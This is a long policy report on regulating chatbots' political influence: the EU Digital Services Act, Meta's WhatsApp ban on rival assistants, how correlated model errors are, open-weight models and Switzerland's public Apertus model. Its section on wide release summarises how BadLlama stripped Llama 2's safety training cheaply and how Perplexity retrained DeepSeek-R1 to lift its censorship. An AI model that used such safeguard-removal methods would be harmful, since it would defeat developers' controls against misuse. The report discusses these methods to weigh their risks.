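OpenAI must assess the risks its service creates at least once a year, and again before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include negative effects on elections, civic discourse, and media freedom and pluralism. OpenAI must take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks it finds. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the assessment for ChatGPT should cover how the system selects, ranks and cites sources. A new voting guide would probably require a fresh assessment, but an overnight edit to the system prompt might not, because OpenAI could say it had not added a feature.

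An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest, although the law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to ten consecutive years. The auditor can confirm that OpenAI considered effects on elections and followed a sensible method, but it will lack a clear standard for judging political answers because the DSA does not define a fair answer about a political party.

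The DSA gives a company three months after receiving its audit report to publish it with its risk assessment. The company may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission gets the full version. The first services designated under the DSA, in April 2023, did not publish their audits until November 2024, 19 months later. If OpenAI takes as long, its first reports will come out in the spring of 2028.

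The law also requires a compliance officer who is independent of the company's operations, can warn its top management directly, and can be removed only with top management's approval. This comes close to Cohen and Suzor's idea of protecting internal oversight roles by statute. An engineer who objected to a political edit could tell the officer, though this would help less if top management had ordered the edit.

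The Act also requires very large services to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling users. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting people switch off ChatGPT's memory might be enough, but she points out that a user can reveal their political leanings within a single conversation, and the chatbot will use them in its next answer. A social network can meet the requirement by offering a feed in date order, but nobody has worked out an equivalent for a conversation.

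Finally, the DSA makes some government pressure visible. When a national authority orders a service to act against illegal content, the order must state its legal basis and its reasons. Every six months, very large services must publish the number of such orders by country and type of content. The Oversight Board wanted AI companies to disclose this kind of information. But the published numbers leave out informal requests and requests about lawful answers.

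### Researchers' access to data

Publicly accessible data is one of two kinds that researchers can obtain under the DSA. Researchers who meet some basic conditions, including those at non-profits, can collect it from very large services. On X this includes millions of posts, but on ChatGPT it includes very little because conversations are private.

Researchers who study chatbots will therefore depend more on the second kind, internal data, which requires official approval. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company is based, Ireland in OpenAI's case. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests, and their project must help people understand the risks the law covers or judge the company's response. A team could ask for an anonymised sample of ChatGPT's answers about an election, with dates and the system prompts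 then in use. The team would learn far more from this than the Oversight Board did through the API. OpenAI could object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it probably would in the case of the prompts.

This procedure has existed only since October 2025, so it has little track record. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention one use that is relevant to chatbots. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the procedure to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites.

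The older right to public data has already failed to get researchers data from X in time for the German election of February 2025. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, had asked for the data to study the election. About two weeks before the vote, a Berlin court ordered X to provide it, but X contested the order.

### Audits and fines so far

The first audits under the DSA were incomplete. In its audit of Facebook, published in November 2024, the accounting firm EY found that Meta met most of the duties it could assess, but gave no conclusion on several that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor has good reason to avoid contradicting a regulator in the middle of a case, but the omission left readers without an outside opinion on the duties most in doubt.

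The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million after a two-year case. It found that X's blue "verified" checkmarks misled users, that its register of advertisements was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The fine gives the right to public data some force, but it came ten months too late to help the researchers in Germany. EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026) records a request by X's parent company to annul a decision and its fines, apparently the ones described here.

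### Audits but no appeal

The *Digital Services Act* gives users two ways to challenge an online platform's decisions. They can complain to the platform free of charge, and a qualified person must supervise the answer. They can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform.

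Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, is one of these bodies. By its first transparency report, in September 2025, it had received almost 10,000 disputes about social media and issued more than 1,500 decisions, ruling against the platform in over three-quarters of them. That figure overstates how often platforms are wrong, since the centre also ruled for the user by default when a platform did not send it the disputed content, and people mostly appeal when they expect to win. Still, many users got a favourable ruling that they could not have got from the platform.

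ChatGPT's users will not have either right, because both apply only to platforms. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would not have helped most of them, because the rights cover only decisions about content that users provide, such as a deleted post or a suspended account, and decisions on reports of illegal content. A user could have appealed if OpenAI removed a custom GPT they had built, but not if ChatGPT gave them a lopsided answer about a referendum, because that answer came from OpenAI's model and was probably legal.

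### A voter who gets a wrong answer

Suppose that in April 2027, two weeks before France's presidential election, a voter in Lyon asks ChatGPT what a small party would do about public television. ChatGPT searches the web and answers that the party would sell the broadcaster, but the party's programme promises to keep it public. The voter notices the mistake and wants OpenAI to correct it for everyone.

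An EU user with a problem to report can start with OpenAI's contact point for EU users, an AI chat window on its help site. The DSA requires that contact points not rely solely on automated tools, and OpenAI also lists an American toll-free number. OpenAI aims to answer "in a timely and proportionate manner", without setting a deadline. This will be the quickest remedy if someone at OpenAI passes the report to an engineer.

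OpenAI also has a form for reporting illegal content. A false statement about a party's television policy is usually legal, so OpenAI could close the report without checking the claim against the party's programme. If ChatGPT had made a false claim about a named candidate, the candidate could have demanded a correction under data protection law. That law does not cover a claim about a party's policy, because the policy is not personal data.

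Since she has no right to appeal internally or go to a dispute body, she can next complain to Arcom, the French regulator, which can pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart and the Commission. She would have to allege that OpenAI broke the DSA, and a single wrong answer is not a breach. The law requires OpenAI to manage risks to elections, so she needs evidence of a pattern of wrong answers.

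A newspaper, a university or the party itself could collect that evidence by asking ChatGPT the same question several hundred times and comparing the answers with the party's programme. If most answers were wrong, and the same happened with other small parties, the Commission could demand information, order OpenAI to preserve its records and open a case. In an urgent case that threatens serious damage to users, it can also order temporary measures before a final decision.

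Even the threat of such an order can work quickly. In April 2024, the Commission threatened to suspend a scheme in TikTok Lite that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it two days later. But the voter cannot make the Commission act, and officials might reasonably hesitate to intervene in a political dispute days before a vote.

French law has also allowed a judge, since 2018, to order measures within 48 hours against false claims that could distort a national election. Anyone with a legitimate interest can apply, so the voter or the party could try. However, the claims must be spread deliberately, artificially or automatically, and on a massive scale. A court might not accept that private answers to separate users meet this test.

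So the voter's most realistic hope is that OpenAI fixes the error voluntarily, perhaps because of embarrassing newspaper coverage. An auditor might examine the episode the following year.

### A political body as enforcer

The Commission's power to act within days could help this voter, but critics of the DSA fear that power. National governments nominate the commissioners, who enforce the DSA but also propose laws and negotiate trade deals. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is about as vague as the "ideological dogmas" in Trump's purchasing order, and a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue might soften its model's answers about the EU without being asked. During a serious threat to public security or health, the Commission can also require very large services to take special measures for up to three months, extendable once.

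The critics have a real example in the letter that Commissioner Thierry Breton published in August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA and warned about harmful content. The Commission said afterwards that its president had not agreed to the letter, and Breton resigned the next month, partly because he had fallen out with her. Nothing came of the warning, but Breton had used his position as an enforcer to comment on a political interview before it took place.

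The Commission can also face pressure from outside Europe. In December 2025, the United States barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, accusing them of trying to censor Americans. A Commission that wants lower American tariffs has a reason to enforce the act less strictly against OpenAI.

Defenders of the DSA point to its procedure. OpenAI did not need the Commission's permission to launch ChatGPT, whereas a Chinese company needs its government's approval to launch a new chatbot. The law bars authorities from requiring a service to monitor everything it carries. Before fining a company for breaking its duties, the Commission must set out preliminary findings, show the company its evidence and consider the reply. The EU's courts can then cancel or change the fine. Defenders also note that the decision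 against X concerned checkmarks, advertising records and data, not anyone's opinions.

The EU's courts sometimes rule against the Commission. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act. Two months later, in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the same court upheld Amazon's designation as a very large platform. Google is now challenging the designation of its Shopping service. MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026) describes several cases about the threshold of 45 million users, including this one.

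These safeguards make it difficult for the Commission to punish a company openly for its model's politics. They offer much less protection against informal pressure, such as a letter or a phone call, because courts review formal decisions and a warning usually isn't one. Amazon's case also took more than two years, far too long to protect a company that has to decide within a week whether to change its model's answer. The law could partly fix this by requiring the Commission and the companies to publish all contacts, including informal ones, about how a model treats political subjects. Officials could still break that rule, but a company that had kept an unpublished email could show it to a judge as evidence that they had.

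## Access for rival chatbots, and whether more models give more views

The DSA sets duties for chatbots that already have users, but it does little to help people reach a rival chatbot to check ChatGPT's answers. Without such access, having several independent providers is not much of a safeguard. Since 2025, a dispute over WhatsApp has tested whether the owner of a popular app may deny that access.

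### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Meta spent several years encouraging businesses to run chatbots on WhatsApp, which it owns. Users could add a chatbot as a contact and message it. By 2025 they could reach ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity this way, along with smaller assistants such as Luzia, from the Spanish company Factoría Elcano, and Poke, from a Californian start-up.

In March 2025, Meta added its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe, with an icon on the main screen and a place in the search bar, neither of which was available to rivals. On 15 October, Meta changed the terms for businesses that connect to WhatsApp. The new terms, quoted by the Italian Competition Authority (2025), barred companies from offering AI there as their main service and let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" what counted as the main service. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders.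 The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones.

The Italian authority had been investigating the pre-installation of Meta AI since July. It added the new terms to the case in November, and on 24 December it announced interim measures, temporary orders a regulator can make before deciding a case. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position, and waiting for a final decision might have caused serious and irreparable harm to competition. Meta had to suspend the new terms in Italy, where WhatsApp has 37 million users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*.

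The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, initially for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In February 2026, it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too. Meta saw no reason for the Commission to intervene, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tells Meta to Allow Room for Rival AI Assistants*. On 4 March, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, but she gave no figures. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

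That did not satisfy the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover plus daily penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission had used its power to impose interim measures only once since its current competition rules took effect in 2004, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

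ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the EEA on 13 July, as Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026) reported. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can, as its president did in 2001 with an interim order that required the data company IMS Health to license its system to competitors. The Commission's main investigation of Meta has no deadline.

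### How much rivals needed WhatsApp

Meta objects that the Commission has given "some of the largest companies in the world" free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company calling this "regulatory overreach." Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots strained its systems. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected both arguments in its full decision, published in October.

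Meta's argument is plausible for the biggest companies. Google's Gemini, Grok and Claude had never been on WhatsApp. OpenAI's count of people using ChatGPT search in the EU rose by about a third between the periods ending September 2025 and March 2026, even though WhatsApp excluded ChatGPT across most of the EEA for the last ten weeks of the later period.

For small companies, the evidence favours the regulators. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. After Meta announced the ban, Elcano expected at most half of its WhatsApp users, and perhaps fewer than a fifth, to follow it elsewhere. OpenAI told the Italian authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that only a small share moved to the app when OpenAI urged them to. Both companies wanted the authority to act, so their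 forecasts deserve some suspicion, but Luzia's 2024 loss is stronger evidence because it had already happened.

OpenAI's own documents also show that it valued WhatsApp. One from June 2025 listed "Counter Meta's distribution advantage" among the company's reasons for being on WhatsApp. In April 2025, Meta had told investors that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of its other apps, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that WhatsApp does not matter.

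It is less clear that access has to be free. Before November 2024, Meta charged for chatbot conversations, and Elcano's payments grew from about $5,000 a month to more than $1 million in a little over a year. That suggests a small company can afford some fee. But a regulator that allowed a fee would have to judge what was reasonable, and Meta would have an incentive to set it just high enough to drive rivals away.

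### One app, many models

During the ban, dozens of AI models existed, but a WhatsApp user in Paris could ask only Meta AI from inside the app. She could install another app in a minute or two, but probably would not if she had no reason to distrust the first answer. This matters most for the referendum in the first section, because the users who most need a second opinion do not know that anyone has changed the answer they got. They are more likely to come across a second opinion by accident if another assistant is already among their contacts.

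A chatbot's memory of past conversations makes it harder for users to switch to a rival. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that an assistant that had become personalised to someone would stand out from its rivals, and he doubted that people would use several for the same purpose. If he is right, people may stay with the first assistant they use even when a better one appears.

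A government can also restrict access to AI products through a company that controls their distribution. In August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese App Store. Officials who wanted to remove ten chatbots from WhatsApp could likewise pressure Meta instead of each developer.

The Commission's order opens WhatsApp to every general-purpose assistant on the same terms, whatever the assistant says about politics. This avoids the opposite danger of officials choosing the chatbots. But the order does not change Meta AI's icon or its place in the search bar, so rivals are available but less visible. The Italian authority is still examining that advantage.

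### Android, choice screens and chat histories

Google has similar power over Android phones. Users can install a rival assistant, but it may not get the same access to the phone's functions as Google's own Gemini. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services equally effective access to the Android features that Gemini uses. It did so under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest digital platforms. A second set of proceedings concerns Google's search data, including whether chatbot providers may receive it. Google objected that more rules could harm users' privacy and security. That is a reasonable concern about an assistant that can read whatever is on the screen, although it applies to Gemini too.

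Another proposal is a choice screen, a list of assistants that a phone shows its owner during setup. Evidence from web search suggests the effect would be modest. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), the economists Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues required Google users to actively choose a search engine, which raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. They also paid some users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted preferred to keep it. Trying an alternative seems to matter more than seeing it on a list. In September 2025, an American judge declined to impose choice screens on Google in the government's search monopoly case, but banned exclusive distribution deals for Gemini.

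If officials decide which chatbots appear on a choice screen, they can leave out one that criticises them. A published rule, such as listing in random order every chatbot with more than a certain number of users, would give them less discretion, though it would favour companies that are already large.

Portable chat histories would reduce the advantage a chatbot gets from remembering its users. EU data protection law already lets people obtain personal data they have provided to a company and take it elsewhere, and ChatGPT users can download their conversations. A standard format would let another assistant read the file, including what the first one had inferred about the user. The file would also reveal the user's politics to the new assistant, so perhaps people should be able to leave out political conversations.

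### Whether different models give different answers

All these measures assume that a second assistant would offer something different. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found less variety than one might expect. The researchers gave 25 models 100 requests that have no single correct answer, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how close they were, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

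When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, for example, nearly all the answers compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver. DeepSeek's V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the United States, were one of the most similar pairs, so different countries of origin did not guarantee variety. The researchers suggest shared training data, or training on text that other models wrote, as possible causes.

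Two answers to the same request will share some vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean they make 80% of the same points. The requests also covered creative writing and advice much more than disputed politics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, is more useful to someone who wants to catch a mistake, because it compares wrong answers. It covers more than 350 models, using two public sets of multiple-choice tests and a job-applicant screening task.

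On one test set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. The more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A user may therefore gain less from consulting the two best assistants than from consulting a good one and a very different one.

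Both studies tested models that are now well out of date, and newer ones might be more or less varied. But models of any age from independent companies could share a slant if they were trained on the same data, such as the public collection in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-scripted text.

### Where models do disagree

Models can differ a great deal on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl, Alexander Rogiers and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe about 4,000 political figures, without mentioning ideology. They had each model judge how favourably its own description portrayed the person. Western and Chinese models favoured different kinds of people, and American models differed among themselves over progressive values. The same model could also give different assessments in different languages.

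The 2026 evidence also suggests that different models give different views. Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties in Convovo's study, and the ten models the Oversight Board tested differed widely in their willingness to criticise governments. Differences between companies do not fully explain this, because the Board found a clear gap even between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

A second model is often worth consulting about a contested political question, but may be of little help with an obscure fact that the whole industry's models get wrong. Disagreement between models is also not valuable in itself. A voter who consults only Grok and GPT gets two partisan recommendations, and perhaps no good account of a third party. She might learn more from one model that sets out several views, if she can trust its developer to keep it that way.

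### How many independent sources five models amount to

A statistical formula shows how much correlation can reduce the value of extra sources. Suppose n models make errors of the same typical size, and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors.

If someone averages the models' answers, unrelated errors partly cancel out. The variance of the average, a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth, is then 1/n of a single model's variance. With correlated errors, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single model's variance. The effective number of independent sources is the number of unrelated models that would do equally well:

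**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

For five models with r = 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred of them would count as 1.66 sources, and the figure could never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If replacing some of the five with differently trained models reduced r to 0.2, the figure would rise to about 2.8.

Competition authorities usually look at market shares instead. Suppose that the five companies have 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of users. Economists can turn these shares into an effective number of competitors by squaring them, adding them up and dividing 1 by the total. Here the total is 0.415, so the result is 2.4. The shares and correlations in this table are illustrative, not measurements of the real market:

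| Five models | Errors unrelated (r = 0) | Errors correlated (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal market shares | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The bottom right figure weights each model's errors by its share of users. Breaking up the largest company so that all five had equal shares would move the market from the bottom row to the top. If r stayed at 0.6, the effective number would rise only from 1.3 to 1.5, even though a competition authority would see a great improvement.

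Nobody has measured r for political answers from today's leading assistants. Some of the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found would happen by chance, so it does not equal a correlation of 0.6. If chance alone would produce agreement a third of the time, a standard correction reduces 60% to 0.4. With 0.4 as a rough stand-in for r, five models are equivalent to 1.9 independent sources.

The formula also suits facts better than opinions, because on a question of values there may be no truth from which to measure an error. Even on facts, it treats agreement as a loss, though models should all agree on the date of an election. It also leaves out the value of a second model in exposing an overnight edit to the first.

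### Open-weight models as a way out

Open-weight models give users an alternative that no distributor or developer can take away. Someone who has downloaded one can keep using it after the developer goes bankrupt, changes its policy or comes under government pressure. They can also compare an old copy with the newest version to see what has changed. Public institutions could add to the supply by building their own, but private companies publish most of the capable open-weight models.

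Few people can run the best of these models, since they need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most users would rely on a hosting company, which could add its own system prompt or filters. But several competing hosts can offer the same model, so a user who suspects one of altering answers can put the same question to another. A downloaded copy also has no information about events after its training unless someone connects it to a search engine, and then the choice of sources can bias its answers, as with Grok.

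The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. That delay hardly matters for explaining a referendum. The state restrictions that can be trained into these models matter more. A European who leaves an American assistant to escape its owner's influence could end up with a model shaped by the Chinese government's rules.

Anyone with the skill and the computing power can try to remove such restrictions. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, an altered version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Perplexity had identified about 300 topics censored in China, collected about 40,000 prompts on them and retrained the model to answer. It reported that the model's reasoning ability was essentially unchanged. This shows that restrictions can be removed, at least on topics that people know to look for. The result may still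 not be neutral, since Perplexity chose the topics and the new answers, and another company could use the same method to add its own slant.

China's government could also forbid companies to publish future models, or the companies could decide that publishing no longer pays. Existing copies would still work, but they would become steadily less useful. Plurality based on open weights therefore depends on several developers in different countries continuing to publish them.

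### The safety objection to wide release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, which protects users from the developer but also protects criminals. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. A company that discovers a dangerous use of a closed model can change the filters or suspend the account. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

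Developers can reduce this risk before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. It is uncertain how well the method would work for a much more capable model that could search for the missing knowledge or work it out.

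Those who favour a plural world argue that wide access to AI is itself a safeguard. They point out that many of the last century's greatest catastrophes came from concentrated power, whereas the case for keeping AI in a few hands relies largely on hypothetical disasters. If almost everyone has a capable model, no single company or government can dominate the rest, and the victims of an attack have the same tools as the attacker. They expect accidents and misuse, as with earlier technologies, but think open societies will cope with these better than with a monopoly that goes wrong.

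This argument is strong for political influence but weaker for weapons, where giving everyone the same capability does not always create a balance. Few people would feel safer if every country and private group had its own biological weapon. A hospital can use AI to repair its software before an intruder finds the flaw, but it cannot develop, test and distribute a vaccine as quickly as someone might release a pathogen.

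The two goals conflict less than they appear to, because a model that can explain both sides of a referendum does not need the ability to help design a pathogen. A rule could restrict the release of weights only when tests find specific dangerous abilities, and allow all other models to circulate regardless of any political slant in their answers. As with other powers to delay a model, the list of abilities would have to be narrow and public, and the tests would have to come before release.

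## Publicly owned AI, from Switzerland's Apertus to government shares in AI companies

A government that does not want its citizens to depend entirely on privately controlled models can fund a public one or take a share in the companies that build the leading ones. Switzerland funded Apertus, a model that public universities trained on a public supercomputer. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for the government to take a share in leading AI companies, and OpenAI has proposed a much smaller public stake.

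### What Switzerland built

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the project received more than 10 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the centre's Alps supercomputer and funding from the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes.

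That is very little by the standards of AI companies. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the main training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding crashes and other lost time. SwissCommunity's *Apertus* gives a critic's figure of 10 million Swiss francs for the cost. This seems low, since 10 million GPU hours at a commercial rent of $2 to $3 each would cost $20 million to $30 million, excluding salaries. The run needed about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released two months before Apertus, needed about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 75 times as many.

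Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* rates the claim that Apertus speaks 1,800 languages as misleading. Post-training covered 149 languages.

The developers took unusual care over consent. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay away, but developers who respect these files usually apply them only to pages they collect afterwards. The Swiss team checked the January 2025 files of the sites that supplied the most text, up to two million of them, and if a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its text from every year back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages. It could also affect the model's politics, because the data may lose a newspaper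 that blocks crawlers but keep a campaign site that allows them.

Apertus is more open than models with only open weights. Besides the weights, the team published its training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data, the post-training data, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The licence allows commercial use.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The developers trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion, and added image and audio input and an optional reasoning mode. The model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, promises to respect opt-outs "where possible". Version 2.0 should arrive in 2027, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

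### Results and users

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first version with open-weight models of about the same size. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
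| Basic programming | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Both rivals were already nine months to a year old. The team also wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland, on which the larger Apertus model, before post-training, scored 60% and Qwen2.5, made by a Chinese company, scored 73%.

Openness explains only part of the gap. OLMo 2, a fully open model from an American non-profit, scored 78% on a test of general knowledge despite being less than half the size of the larger Apertus model. However, it focuses on English and did slightly worse than Apertus on the multilingual version of the test.

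The team had not yet published benchmark results for version 1.5 when it released the model, but the Zurich digital agency Liip ran a small comparison with a current commercial model. Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that Apertus gave good answers to 15 of 20 questions, compared with 19 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance. Liip also scored faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer, at 0.61 for Apertus and 0.80 for Luna.

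Ibrahim reports four million downloads of Apertus, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions, though a download doesn't show that anyone used the model. The clearest success is in the canton of Ticino, where officials translate between Italian, German, Ukrainian and other languages, often in confidential files. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a translation system that keeps those files inside the administration. According to CSCS (2026), the Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

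Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the same announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That goal is sensible for a translation system but less adequate for a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to check ChatGPT's account of a referendum against a model they have never heard of. A model can explain a referendum without frontier abilities in mathematics or programming, but it has to stick to the sources, and Liip's test suggests that Apertus is still weak at that.

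### Looking for steering in a fully open model

Suppose a researcher suspects that Apertus favours the Swiss government's side in referendums. With a closed model, she could do little more than compare answers. But she can search Apertus's training text for ministries' press releases, much as Waight and colleagues searched a public collection for Chinese state propaganda. She can also read the post-training examples, run the model without a system prompt, and put the same questions to the versions from before and after post-training to find out when the slant appeared.

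According to the technical report, the developers wanted Apertus to handle controversial subjects in line with the Swiss AI Charter, 11 principles they had drafted from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. To do this, they used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is subject to China's content rules. Qwen picked out the controversial prompts in an existing collection, and the developers added prompts from two other datasets to bring the total to about 73,000. Qwen also scored possible answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the Charter. The developers then trained Apertus towards the higher-scoring answers, so Qwen helped determine how Apertus discusses politics.

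This doesn't prove that Apertus has a Chinese slant. Qwen was applying a Swiss text, and most of the prompts probably had nothing to do with China. But anyone can check by taking the questions about Taiwan or Xi Jinping, having a different model score the same answers, and seeing whether the ranking changes. Outsiders can't run this test on ChatGPT or Claude because they don't have the answers or the scores.

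The developers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the Charter, and 97% of the responses that took a side agreed with its principles. This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because few people would object to an AI that is accurate and respectful, and respondents weren't asked what a neutral answer about immigration or nuclear power would look like.

Openness has limits as a check. Repeating the training would take millions of GPU hours, so hardly anyone can confirm that the published data produced the published weights. The documents are useful only if someone with the right skills reads them, and they don't cover any instructions that a host adds to the model.

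### A public service to run the model

The larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and the developers' instructions for running it are written for four GPUs. Most people therefore need someone else to run it for them.

A non-profit called Public AI provides access to Apertus outside the universities. Its *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a free chat website, where people can use the smaller model without logging in, and a platform for developers. A local newspaper could use the platform to build a tool on Apertus without buying chips. CSCS runs a separate service for Swiss academics.

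Each version of a model is trained once, but the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Public AI relies on computing power from partners that include Amazon Web Services and Intel, so this alternative to big technology companies still partly depends on them. If Amazon withdrew, another host could run the same model, but someone would have to pay for the computing power.

Having one organisation build the model and another run it also divides power over it. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that EPFL neither operates Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot based on Apertus, nor manages its users' data. A Swiss minister who pressured EPFL could perhaps influence the next version of Apertus, but EPFL would have no Alpha Chat conversations to hand over.

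The drawback is that Apertus's developers learn less from users than a company with its own popular chatbot does. In September 2026 they began addressing this through a partnership with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo. Users can choose to give feedback, which the researchers will use to improve the model, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

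### The case for public AI

Apertus fits the wider idea of public AI described in a 2025 white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and Open Future, a European think tank. The paper treats public AI as infrastructure that should be open to everyone, serve public purposes and be under public control. It recommends that governments invest in computing power, data and models together, so that at least one fully open model stays close to the best commercial ones.

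Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier have argued for a "public option" in AI, a government-backed model that would compete with private ones rather than replace them. They say its developers would not need to please advertisers or investors and could explain their choices in public. Companies would have to offer something better than the public model, as private schools must where state schools are good.

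The most practical objection is that people will ignore a public model that is worse than the free version of ChatGPT. Federico Magnolfi, who works with Apertus at the Ticino company Artificialy, estimated that when the first version launched, it was about two years behind the best American models. The public sector can still guarantee a public model some users, as Ticino has. The wider public would need a reason to switch, such as privacy or a well-tested guide to an election.

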